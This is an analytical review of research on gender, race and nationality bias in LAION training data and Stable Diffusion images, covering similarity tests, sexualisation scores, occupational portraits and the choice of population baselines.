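Let $p_g$ be the share of faces in a group, $p_y$ the share with some expression, and $p_{gy}$ the share with both. If group and expression were unrelated, $p_{gy}$ would equal $p_g p_y$. When the real overlap is larger than that,

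$$Z=\frac{p_{gy}-p_g p_y}{\min(p_g,p_y)-p_g p_y}$$

The numerator is the excess overlap, and the denominator is the largest excess that the sizes of the two categories allow. When the overlap is smaller than expected, the formula divides the shortfall by the largest possible shortfall, $p_g p_y-\max(0,\,p_g+p_y-1)$. Z therefore ranges from −1 (the smallest possible overlap) to 1 (the largest).

For men and anger, Z was 0.42. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 faces are male and 50 are angry. With no association, 30 of the angry faces would be male. At most, all 50 could be male, which is 20 more than expected. A Z of 0.42 means that the actual excess is 42% of that maximum, or about 8, so about 38 of the angry faces are male. That is 77% of angry faces, compared with 60% of all faces. The percentage doesn't depend on the number of angry faces, as long as there are fewer angry faces than male ones.

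The same arithmetic turns the other main results into percentages:

| Combination | Z | Share with no association | Share implied by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men among angry faces | 0.42 | 60% | 77% |
| Women among happy faces | 0.19 | 40% | 51% |
| Women among faces aged 20 to 29 | 0.35 | 40% | 61% |
| Women among Middle Eastern faces | −0.32 | 40% | 27% |

The second and third rows rely on the assumption that happy faces, and faces of people in their twenties, each make up less than 40% of the total. Women make up only about half of the happy faces, so the "happy woman" stereotype is weaker than it sounds. The link between gender and age is stronger. Women outnumber men among people in their twenties, even though men are the majority overall, but women are under-represented from the age of 30 (or 40, by DeepFace's estimates).

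The 95% confidence intervals are narrow, for instance 0.40 to 0.43 for men and anger, but they account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the classifiers. Emo-AffectNet, which classified expressions, is right about two-thirds of the time on its own test set. Random mistakes would make an association look weaker than it is, but systematic ones could create it, for instance if the classifier labelled neutral male faces as angry. It could have learned to do so because datasets of facial expressions often have the same skew. They commonly contain too many women among the happy faces, according to *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*.

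Human labels support part of the result. Workers in the study by Garcia and colleagues also labelled women happy more often than men, and men neutral more often than women. They saw women posing about twice as often as men (43% against 21%) and men playing sport about five times as often as women (27% against 5%). However, they agreed with each other even less about emotion than about ethnicity, and they labelled only 2% of people sad, afraid or angry, too few to say much about angry men.

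### Why the counts differ

| | LAION-400M | Re-LAION-5B | Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was labelled | 199.9 million people | 79,902 faces | 35,347 people |
| Labelled by | Classifier | Two classifiers | Three workers each |
| Men | 42% (55% of those given a gender) | 57% to 61%, or over 70% | 64% |
| White | 28% (57% of those given a race) | 50% to 60% | 62.5% |

The three counts of race are close when the unclear boxes are excluded. The 28% figure for LAION-400M is low mainly because the classifier used there had an "unclear" label, whereas FairFace and DeepFace assign a race to every face.

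The counts of men remain further apart, ranging from 55% to 64% without DeepFace. Part of the difference may come from labelling whole people instead of faces. Online clothes shops often crop out the model's head, so a count of faces misses some people whom a count of bodies includes. If most of these models are women, the count of faces will show a higher share of men. Nobody has tested this, and the datasets also differ.

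Dead links are a more serious problem for the count from Re-LAION-5B. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which would be right if the images they retrieved were a random selection. But 54% of their sample was missing, and websites that vanish or reorganise may show different people from those that last. If 59% of the surviving faces were male but only 50% of the lost ones were, the original figure would have been 54%. Many of the lost images were still online in 2022, when Stable Diffusion's developers trained versions 1.x and 2.x. The LAION-400M count is much less affected because it used a copy downloaded in 2022, with only 9% of the images missing.

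Neither team counted people in the high-scoring subsets that Stable Diffusion 1.x was mostly trained on. The closest match is the English half of Re-LAION-5B, where about 57% of faces are male, as estimated using FairFace.

### Equal shares or the world's population

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compare each racial group's share with an equal share, which is about 16% for their six categories. The equal share depends on the number of categories. With the seven used for LAION-400M, it is 14%. Black people make up almost exactly that share of the people with a race label, so by this standard LAION-400M does not under-represent them.

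Wei and colleagues estimate from United Nations figures that about 11% of the world's people are white and 17% are Black. These estimates are rough because the researchers assigned most countries to a single race. Compared with these world figures instead, LAION-400M shows about five times too many white people and slightly too few Black people.

One could instead compare an English-language dataset with the population of an English-speaking country. In the 2020 census, about 58% of people in the United States identified as white and not Hispanic, almost the same as the white share in LAION-400M, so the dataset would look roughly representative, at least for white people. That comparison suits a model meant for American users, but anyone in the world can download Stable Diffusion. The choice of population hardly matters for gender, because women are about half of each of these populations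 and fewer than half of the people in both datasets.

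## Images of "a person" and of women from 27 countries

Men and white people each make up more than half of the people whom researchers could label in LAION's datasets. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 2.1 also draws light-skinned men when a prompt specifies no gender or place. During the tests, they noticed that the model sexualised women from some countries much more than women from others.

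### Comparing two prompts

Ghosh and Caliskan began every prompt with "a front-facing photo of", followed by "a person", "a man", "a woman" or "a person of nonbinary gender". They used these four prompts alone and then with each of six continents and 27 countries, as in "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru". They generated 50 images for each of the 136 prompts.

CLIP turned every image into a vector. To compare "a person" with "a man", the researchers computed the cosine similarity between each of the 50 images of a person and each of the 50 images of a man, and averaged the 2,500 results:

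$$S(A,B)=\frac{1}{50\cdot 50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\cos(a_i,b_j)$$

The score also depends on how varied the images are. If all the vectors have length 1, $S(A,B)$ is the dot product of the two sets' average vectors, and a varied set has a shorter average because its vectors partly cancel out. Varied images therefore score lower against any images, including others from the same prompt. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, used the same prompts and model version, and found that each image of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.67 to 0.83 with the other 49. If two prompts score about 0.75, their images are about as alike as two batches of images of "a person".

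### Whom "a person" resembles

| Prompt compared with "a person" | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Person from the USA | 0.77 |
| Person from the UK | 0.76 |
| Person from Australia | 0.74 |
| Man | 0.64 |
| Woman | 0.59 |
| Person from Japan | 0.47 |
| Person from India | 0.43 |
| Person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |
| Person from Nigeria | 0.39 |
| Person from Ethiopia | 0.34 |
| Person from Papua New Guinea | 0.31 |

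Naming the USA in the prompt hardly changed the images, while naming Ethiopia or Papua New Guinea changed them a great deal. Ghosh and Caliskan saw light-skinned faces for "a person" and for the prompts that produced the most similar images, and dark-skinned faces for the prompts that produced the least similar ones.

The evidence that "a person" means a man is weaker. The scores for "man" and "woman" differ by only 0.05, compared with 0.46 between the USA and Papua New Guinea. Nor can the gap be read as a share of men. Suppose that a share $p$ of the "person" images show men and the rest show women, that images of the same gender have an average similarity of $s$, and that images of different genders have one of $d$. Then

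$$S(\text{person},\text{man})-S(\text{person},\text{woman})=(2p-1)(s-d)$$

A gap of 0.05 means that about 62% of the images show men if $s-d$ is 0.2, and that all of them do if $s-d$ is 0.05. Ghosh and Caliskan do not report how similar the images of men and women are, so either could be true.

The result is persuasive more because it is consistent than because it is large. The researchers repeated the comparison for each continent and country, for instance between "a person from France" and "a man from France". The images of a person were closer to those of a man than to those of a woman in 29 of the 33 places. The exceptions were Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt, where they were closer to those of a woman, and Papua New Guinea, where there was a tie.

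Other studies found the same tendency by different methods. Garcia and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 captions from Conceptual Captions and labelled 100 of the resulting images by hand. Where the caption used neutral words such as "person" or "student", 47.4% of the people looked like men and 35.5% like women, while 54.0% had lighter skin and 26.6% darker skin. With so few images, chance could explain the gap between men and women but is unlikely to explain the gap in skin tone. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* compared the objects in the images. Across several sets of prompts and versions of the model, neutral prompts produced objects more typical of the "masculine" images than of the "feminine" ones.

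Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan also asked 133 people to choose 20 of the 50 "person" images and rank them by how well each matched their expectations. One of the three most typical images, with an average similarity of 0.81 to the rest, came last for 39 participants. The image they most often placed near the top was only the 40th most typical. This shows that the model's most typical person is not what users have in mind, though the rankings alone are not enough to tell whether race, gender or just an odd-looking picture put them off.

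### CLIP as the judge

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites earlier work by Wolfe and Caliskan, which found that CLIP tends to label white and male faces simply as "person" but includes race or gender in its labels for others. If CLIP is more sensitive to skin colour when a face is dark, it could exaggerate the distance between "a person" and "a person from Nigeria".

Ghosh and Caliskan reply that Stable Diffusion itself uses CLIP's vectors, so CLIP's biases are part of what they are measuring. This reply is weak because Stable Diffusion uses only a text encoder, while the similarity scores come from an image encoder. They also describe the model's text encoder as OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but version 2.1 uses OpenCLIP's ViT-H.

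Their visual check is a better defence. They compared pairs of images without using the scores and sorted them into five categories, from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". The categories closely matched the ranges of the CLIP scores, with a kappa of 0.84. They apparently did the sorting themselves, so independent raters would have made the check stronger. Still, the difference in skin tone is visible in the sample images they published.

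### The missing people of Oceania

Naming a continent in the prompt did not produce images showing the full range of people who live there. Images of "a person from Oceania" had a similarity of 0.77 to images of a person from Australia and 0.74 to images of a person from New Zealand, but only 0.31 to images of a person from Papua New Guinea. The sample images show light-skinned people for Oceania, Australia and New Zealand, and dark-skinned people for Papua New Guinea.

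Images of "a person", with no place specified, also had a similarity score of 0.31 with images of Papua New Guineans. Adding "from Oceania" therefore did not increase the similarity, even though Papua New Guinea is the region's second most populous country and most of its people are Indigenous.

Ghosh and Caliskan call this the erasure of Indigenous people. They overstate the case by writing that Indigenous people are the majority in Oceania. Australia has about 26 million inhabitants and New Zealand about 5 million, most of them not Indigenous, while Papua New Guinea has about 10 million. A sample in proportion to population would show mostly Australians, but about 11 in every 50 pictures would show Papua New Guineans. The similarity scores suggest that the model generated few or none.

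The finding is less certain for individual countries. The University of Washington (2023), where both authors worked, quotes Ghosh as saying that an Indigenous person looking at the images of Australians "is not going to see their identity represented". Indigenous people make up about 4% of Australia's population, so a random sample of 50 Australians would include about two on average, and about one in seven such samples would include none. Appearance also doesn't reliably show who is Indigenous.

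One set of figures for Papua New Guinea looks wrong. In the published table, images of a person from the country have a similarity score of 0.31 with images of a man, a woman and a non-binary person from there. This would mean that pictures of Papua New Guineans resemble one another no more than they resemble pictures of "a person" with no country specified, which is hard to believe. The sample images support the main finding, but the exact score needs checking.

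Images for other continents also resembled some countries more than others. Images of "a person from Asia" were much closer to those for China (0.73) and Japan (0.72) than to those for India (0.49) or Bangladesh (0.42), although India has about as many people as China. Images of "a person from Africa" were much closer to those for Nigeria (0.73) than to those for Egypt (0.30).

### Less variety for poorer countries

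Ghosh and Caliskan also measured how much the images from a single prompt differed. They report variances of 0.10 to 0.12 for the USA, the UK, Canada, Germany, Australia and New Zealand, and less than 0.01 for Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Their explanation is that the model was trained on many more pictures of people from the first group, and on mostly stereotyped pictures of people from the second.

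The size of this difference is doubtful. A variance of 0.10 means a standard deviation of 0.32, which is implausibly large for similarities between front-facing portraits. The researchers may have measured spread in some other way. If the direction of the difference is right, it strengthens the earlier result for Ethiopia, because uniform images should score higher in every comparison, yet the Ethiopian ones scored only 0.34 with "a person".

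Less varied images of a nationality are not always more stereotyped. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) compared images of several nationalities from Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which was made by a company founded by some of Stable Diffusion's original developers. Stable Diffusion 2 drew Indian people with less variety than the newer models but with fewer stereotyped attributes. It drew Iranians mainly as men, mostly in turbans, and every sampled image of Iranians from Stable Diffusion 3 showed a man in a turban and religious clothing. These are descriptions of samples rather than counts.

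### Blacked-out images of women

Stable Diffusion's safety checker replaces images it classifies as explicit with black squares. Ghosh and Caliskan noticed many black squares among the images of women from Latin America, Mexico and Egypt. Ghosh told the University of Washington that this "sort of hit us in the face" and that they had not set out to study it.

They then ran the visible images through a separate open-source detector that scores each image in five categories: pornography, "sexy", pornographic drawing, other drawing and neutral. The table shows the average scores they published for women from 11 of the 27 countries. The last column adds the two scores.

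| Woman from | "Sexy" | "Neutral" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

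The average "sexy" score was 0.04 for "a man" and 0.06 for "a person", compared with 0.26 for "a woman". The researchers also examined the images. Although every prompt asked for a front-facing photo, American and European women appeared mostly in headshots, while many images of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips.

The title attributes the pattern to women of colour in general, but the evidence is strong only for Latin American women and is weak or contrary for the others. Women from Ethiopia and Japan scored lower than women from the UK. Women from Egypt scored lower than women from the USA, although the abstract lists Egyptian women among the most sexualised. Ghosh and Caliskan count an image as explicit if its "sexy" score exceeds its "neutral" score, and only the averages for Venezuela, Colombia, Peru and Mexico meet that rule. India's average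 is far from meeting it, and its "sexy" score is only slightly above the American one. The prompts also name countries rather than races, and many Latin American women are white.

The sexualized images of women probably stem from pornographic websites' use of words such as "Latina" in captions. Ghosh and Caliskan suggest that the human annotators of LAION's images may also have contributed, but LAION took its captions from alt-text rather than from annotators. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced these images even though Stability AI had filtered the model's training data for explicit content.

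### Errors in the scores

The scores for the five categories are meant to be probabilities, so they should add up to 1 for each image, and so should their averages. But in nine of the 11 rows, two categories alone add up to more than 1, and rounding can explain this only in the American row. The paper also describes each score as an average of 2,500 values, although 50 images give only 50 values per category. The averages may cover different images for different categories, or the description may have been copied from the similarity test. The ranking could still be right despite such a mistake, but a score of 0.77 can't be read as "77% of the images".

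Some figures also differ between parts of the paper. The UK's "sexy" score is 0.16 in the table and 0.11 in the text. The abstract swaps the similarity scores for Africa and Asia. The paper gives an average of 7 to 10 black squares per 50 images for the affected countries, but 17 in 150 for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru together, which is fewer than six per 50. These discrepancies don't affect the contrast between Venezuela and the UK, but they suggest that small differences deserve little weight.

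The black squares hide the images that the safety checker rated worst, so the true scores for Latin American women are probably higher, but only modestly. Giving all 17 hidden images a score of 1 would raise the three countries' average from 0.71 to 0.74 if the researchers left the black squares out of the average, or to 0.82 if they counted them as zero.

Ghosh and Caliskan accept that the detector could have biases of its own, but they argue that it misses explicit images more often than it raises false alarms, as an earlier test found. That test, in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022), used 200 images of 18-year-olds from an older generator. Two researchers judged 75% and 88% of the female images to be sexualised, while the detector flagged 47%. They judged 9% and 12% of the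 male images to be sexualised, while the detector flagged 3%.

The detector misses many sexualised images, but it can still exaggerate differences between groups. The human raters found sexualised images seven or eight times as often among the women as among the men, and the detector about 16 times as often. Wolfe and colleagues did not test whether it is equally accurate for women from different countries. If it reacts to warm lighting, bare shoulders or beach scenes, it could exaggerate the difference between Venezuela and the UK. Ghosh and Caliskan's own inspection makes it unlikely that the detector created the whole difference, but a count by independent raters would show how much of it is real.

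### A different ranking in version 1.4

The low score for Japan is surprising given an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on data that had not been filtered for explicit content. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) generated 100 images for each of 50 countries with prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body". A nudity classifier detected exposed genitals in more than 75% of the Japanese images, the highest rate of any country, compared with an average of 35%. Rates were generally higher for countries in Europe, Asia and Oceania than for those in Africa and the Americas.

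The training data showed a similar pattern. Of the 100 images in LAION-2B-en that CLIP placed closest to "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the five countries with the highest shares of explicit images. As with the searches in the 2021 audit, these results may partly reflect CLIP's associations.

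The two studies differ too much to contradict each other directly. The word "body" makes nudity more likely, while "a front-facing photo" describes a portrait. Schramowski and colleagues counted exposed genitals, and Ghosh and Caliskan's "sexy" category covers milder images. The studies also used versions of Stable Diffusion with different text encoders and training data. Together, the results suggest that there is no fixed ranking of nationalities. The wording of the prompt determines which training captions influence the image, so a country associated with pornography in one phrase may not be in another.

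In version 2.0, the average rate for the "body" prompts was 12%, compared with 36% for version 1.4 in the same comparison. On a separate set of sexual prompts, the rate of inappropriate images fell only from 35% to 29%. Schramowski and colleagues do not give version 2.0's figures for individual countries, so the filter could have reduced nudity evenly or left the rates for some nationalities far above the rest.

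They also proposed a way to steer version 1.4 away from explicit images without retraining it. At each step, the program runs the network once more with a list of unwanted concepts, such as "nudity" and "violence", and pushes the image away from them. This reduced the average nudity rate for the "body" prompts to about 9% and Japan's to 12%. Countries with higher rates without the method still tended to have higher rates with it (rank correlation 0.52). When Ghosh and Caliskan informally tried the method on prompts that had produced "sexy" scores of 0.6 to 0.8, the scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5.

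### Sexual associations in CLIP

Some of the difference between women and men could come from the text encoder. Wolfe and colleagues tested nine CLIP-type models with 20 photographs each of female and male scientists, doctors and executives. They compared how closely each picture matched phrases such as "person to kiss" with how closely it matched job titles. On this measure, eight of the nine models associated female executives with such phrases significantly more strongly than male executives. Seven did the same for doctors and three for scientists.

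OpenAI's ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.x uses, showed a large effect for doctors (1.11 standard deviations) and a medium one for executives (0.68), but none for scientists. Another experiment measured how closely the models linked photographs of ten women, each shown once in a black shirt and once in a bra, with phrases such as "angry woman" and "woman". Most models linked anger and sadness more closely to the clothed photographs. ViT-L/14 showed no significant effect for these emotions, while the only model trained on LAION-400M showed the largest effect of the nine. All ten women were white, so the experiment cannot explain differences between nationalities.

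Wolfe and colleagues then generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detector or the safety checker flagged 42% of the images for the prompt "an 18 year old girl", but never more than 9% of the images of boys. The word "girl" may account for part of this gap, because pornographic sites commonly use it for adult women.

### Why the safety checker's flags are hard to interpret

Garcia and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one image for each of 4,614 ordinary captions, and the safety checker flagged 36 of the results. Captions taken from images that showed only women made up 35% of all the captions but produced 52% of the flagged results.

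This evidence is weak. The published percentages fit a total of 31 flagged images rather than 36, and 16 of the 31 came from captions of women. If the checker had ignored gender, 16 or more would still have come from these captions about one time in 25. The researchers also checked age, skin tone and ethnicity, which made it more likely that they would find a striking result by chance.

Even a larger sample would not establish the cause, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge. Stable Diffusion may generate more explicit images from captions of women, or the checker may be more likely to flag harmless pictures of women. The second explanation is plausible because the checker compares an image's CLIP vector with a list of preset sexual concepts, and CLIP associates some pictures of professional women with sex. To test the two explanations, people would have to rate how revealing all the generated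 images are without seeing the flags, then check whether equally revealing pictures of men and women were equally likely to be blacked out. The same doubt applies to Ghosh and Caliskan's black squares, but not to the visible images, which they examined by other means.

### Later versions of Stable Diffusion

Nobody appears to have repeated the 27-country test on Stable Diffusion XL, 3 or 3.5. The closest evidence on sexual content is in *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which tested versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL on 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images. The safety checker flagged 20.9% of the images from 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from XL. Version 2.1 still generated nude women for some prompts that only named an artistic style.

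The comparison probably overstates the improvement in the newer versions. Wu and colleagues chose 400 of the prompts only from those whose existing images, made by early versions of Stable Diffusion, were labelled explicit. These prompts were therefore known to produce explicit images with the 1.x models, but not known to do so with later ones. The decline is also measured across all prompts together, so it does not show whether the newer versions treat women from Venezuela and the UK similarly.

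When prompts don't specify race, most generated nudity shows white people. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found mainly white and Asian people in explicit images from several Stable Diffusion models, and *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models* reports mostly white nudity from the ten most downloaded models. Both papers describe the same unusual anatomical errors, so they may well report the same experiment.

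This result is compatible with the sexualisation of Latin American women. If a hypothetical model drew 900 white women and sexualised 10% of them, and drew 50 Latina women and sexualised 60%, white women would make up 90 of the 120 sexualised images, even though each Latina woman was six times as likely to be sexualised.

More recent tests of sexualisation have had mixed results. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found no consistent difference by race in how revealing generated images were, although Stable Diffusion and FLUX produced more revealing images than two competitors. Human raters in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) judged images of women from neutral prompts less sexualised than images from negatively worded prompts. Neither result covers nationality, and both papers used different prompts from "a front-facing photo of a woman".

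The light-skinned default has lasted longer. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared versions 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium on prompts about jobs. The share of people who looked white rose slightly from the oldest version to the newest, while the share who looked Asian fell from 18.0% to 15.2%. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) found that FLUX.1 was more biased towards white people and men than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

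## Occupations and character traits in generated portraits

Stable Diffusion 2.1 tends to draw someone light-skinned when a prompt asks only for "a person". Three studies from 2022 and 2023 tested early versions with more specific prompts, such as a judge, a cook or an attractive face. All three found that women were scarce in images of well-paid or male-dominated jobs. Their results differ on how far the images depart from the real workforce, partly because the studies covered different jobs and used different measures.

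### Ten traits and ten jobs

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that began "a photo of the face of". Ten ended in a description, such as "an attractive person" or "a terrorist", and ten in an occupation. The researchers generated 100 images for each prompt.

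For each description, they published ten randomly chosen images and reported what they saw, but did not count who appeared. "An attractive person" produced faces with pale skin, blue eyes or long straight hair. "A poor person", "a thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown-skinned men with dark hair and beards. If all ten images share a feature, at least about three-quarters of the full hundred very probably do, but ten are too few to distinguish 80% from 100%.

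Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP to classify the perceived gender and race of the people in the generated occupation portraits. They averaged the CLIP vectors of the Chicago volunteers' portraits for each group (male, female, white, Black and Asian), then gave each generated face the gender and race whose averages were closest. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States, and every generated housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant was female.

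The race labels may be unreliable because the method has no average for Latino, Middle Eastern or South Asian faces and assigns them to the nearest of its three averages. The US workforce figures record Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, and most Hispanic workers are counted as white. An image of a Latina housekeeper may therefore be labelled non-white, while a real Latina housekeeper would usually be counted as white. This would exaggerate the gap in non-white share between the images and the workforce for low-paid jobs with many Hispanic workers.

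Chefs in the United States earn nearly twice as much as cooks, but a larger share of cooks are white. In the generated images, most chefs were white and most cooks were not. This comparison is harder to dismiss because an error that affected both sets of images equally could not have reversed the order.

### Prompts that contradict the stereotype

In version 1.4, asking for something other than the default did not always work. For "a white poor person", Bianchi and colleagues report that most of the faces still had darker skin, some of them with blue eyes. The prompt "a white terrorist" often produced people with long beards, and "A photo of an African man and his mansion" produced a simple hut or a broken building. Adding "from diverse cultures" gave a wider range of software developers and flight attendants, but the images of terrorists stayed much the same.

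The researchers conclude that the model is "fundamentally unable to disentangle" poverty from Blackness, but a few examples can't establish this. Early versions of Stable Diffusion often ignored an adjective or applied it to the wrong thing, and dark-skinned faces with blue eyes look like that kind of mistake. A fair test would also count how often the model follows prompts that don't contradict a stereotype, such as "a white rich person". If it followed those far more often, the stereotype would explain the failures.

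The failure may also be less common in version 3, which follows prompts better because of its training captions. Repeating the test on version 3 would take an afternoon, but none of the later measurements of versions 3 and 3.5 described below include the contradiction.

### Twenty-four clusters in place of race and gender labels

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) objected to assigning a race or gender to people who do not exist, so in *Stable Bias* they compared pictures with other pictures. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 on 146 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, generating 210 images per occupation with each system.

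They first made a reference set of 2,040 images from 68 prompts such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work". The prompts combined 17 options for ethnicity with four for gender, counting "unspecified" as an option for each. They then used BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, to turn each image into a vector that describes the person shown.

A program then sorted the vectors into clusters. It started with every image as a cluster of its own and repeatedly merged the pair whose merger added least to the spread within clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $n_A$ and $n_B$ images and average vectors $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the added spread is

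$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

The program stopped at 24 clusters. The researchers described each cluster using the most common words in its prompts, and assigned every occupation image to a cluster. One cluster, made up mainly of images from prompts for white men or for white people of unspecified gender, received 40.1% of the occupation images.

This method can detect combinations, such as Black women, that separate counts of race and gender miss. It also doesn't require assigning every face to a census category. But the reference images also contain stereotypes. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many Native American headdresses among the generated pictures, so an accountant with Native American features and no headdress could easily be assigned to another cluster. The percentages also depend on the number of clusters, which the researchers chose.

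To compare the images with the US workforce, the researchers ranked the occupations by their share of women and split them into fifths. They counted an image as associated with women if "woman" was one of the two most common gender words in its cluster.

| Occupations, by share of women | US workforce | SD 1.4 | SD 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
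| Middle | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Version 1.4's share of women was close to the workforce's in the most gender-segregated jobs and below it in the mixed ones. The clusters measure gender indirectly, but a second method gave nearly the same totals. The five figures for version 1.4 average 38.6%, and in captions of the images written by a separate model, 38.0% of those that mentioned gender mentioned a woman.

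The table's averages cover about 29 occupations and can hide extremes like the 100% female nurses and housekeepers that Bianchi's team found, because an occupation with too many women offsets one with too few. Bianchi's team also chose several occupations because they were already imbalanced, so the larger survey gives a better idea of the typical job.

Version 2 produced fewer images associated with women than version 1.4 in every fifth. Stability AI's strict filter for explicit content may be responsible if it removed more pictures of women than of men. According to Luccioni and colleagues, OpenAI found that a similar filter made DALL·E 2 more biased. But version 2 also had a new text encoder, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect.

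### Bloomberg's test of pay, skin tone and crime

In the best-known test, reporters for Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) generated 5,100 portraits with Stable Diffusion, 300 for each of 17 prompts. Seven prompts named jobs usually considered well paid in the United States, seven named low-paid jobs, and three were "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". The article does not state which version of Stable Diffusion the reporters used.

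The reporters labelled perceived gender by eye. A program averaged the colour of the facial skin in each image and assigned the average to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. Types 1 to 3 counted as lighter skin and types 4 to 6 as darker.

Lighter-skinned men were the majority in all seven well-paid jobs. Across the whole set, there were almost three men for every woman. *Stable Biases*, a news summary of the investigation, reports that women exceeded their share of the US workforce in only four jobs, all low-paid. It is also the source of the figures for doctors and engineers below.

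| Prompt | Generated images | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3% women | 34% women |
| Doctor | 7% women | 39% women |
| Engineer | 1 woman in 300 | 14% women |
| Fast-food worker | 70% darker skin | 70% white |
| Social worker | 68% darker skin | 65% white |
| Inmate | Over 80% darker skin | Under half people of colour |

The gender results are solid because people looked at every picture and the gaps are large. The skin-tone results are less certain because a program that averages pixels cannot distinguish dark skin from dim light. If Stable Diffusion draws executives in bright offices and inmates in dim cells, the same face would get a darker score in the cell. Bloomberg does not report having people check the skin-tone labels, which would have shown how much lighting affected the scores.

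Lighting is unlikely to explain all of the difference between occupations. *Newer Is Not Fairer* examined images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, using DeepFace to estimate race instead of measuring skin tone. Of 20 occupations, social workers had the lowest share of people labelled white (46.8%) and judges the highest (68.8%). Bloomberg found the same order, with a larger gap.

Bloomberg compares skin tone with race, though it acknowledges that they are not the same. Many Latino and South Asian people have skin in the darker half of the scale, and so do some white people. The US figures also count most Hispanic fast-food workers as white. Both problems make the gaps in the last three rows look larger than they are.

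The article also suggests that five darker-skinned inmates for every lighter-skinned one "may speak to the reality" that Black Americans are imprisoned at nearly five times the white rate. But a fivefold rate does not produce five times as many prisoners, because Black Americans are a much smaller group than white Americans.

*Stable Bias* found less over-representation of Black people in particular. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, 16.8% of version 1.4's images fell into clusters associated with Black people, compared with a Black workforce share of 22.1%. Both results could be right, because the darker half of Bloomberg's scale includes other groups and Bloomberg covered only a small selection of low-paid jobs. But the two studies together don't support the claim that Stable Diffusion generally depicts people in low-paid jobs as Black.

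### One occupation, three baselines

The software developers from version 1.4, 99% of whom CLIP labelled white, show how much the choice of baseline matters.

| Baseline | White share of baseline | Excess in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of white, Black and Asian people | 33% | 66 points |
| US software developers (2021) | 56% | 43 points |
| World population | About 11% | 88 points |

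White people are heavily over-represented against all three baselines, but the size of the bias doubles between the second row and the third. Once a model improves, the choice of baseline determines whether it counts as biased. A version that drew 56% of developers as white would match the US workforce exactly, but would still over-represent white people by 23 percentage points compared with equal shares and by 45 compared with the world population.

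Bloomberg defends its US baseline by pointing out that American data dominates the web and that most training captions are in English. This is a reason to expect the images to resemble America, but it doesn't show that they should, since people in Lagos and Delhi use the same model. Bianchi and colleagues offer some support for the expectation. They found that version 1.4's pictures of "a front door" were closer to its pictures of a front door in North America than to those of one in Asia or Africa 99% of the time. They did not include Europe, so the default may be broadly Western.

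World population has the opposite weakness, because software developers are not spread evenly across the world. A worldwide count of developers by race would be better, but countries record race too differently for anyone to compile one. Researchers can at least attempt a global comparison for gender. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, compared commercial generators with both US and global labour figures, which he had language models look up. Across 25 male-dominated professions, the share of men in the generated images was 12 percentage points above the US figure, but only 8 points above the global one. One generator, Google's Imagen 4 Fast, slightly exaggerated the gender gap compared with US figures and slightly understated it compared with global ones.

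Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Generative AI*, report that images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E 2 under-represented women and African Americans even more than Google's image results did. If so, the generators added to the bias already present in online images.

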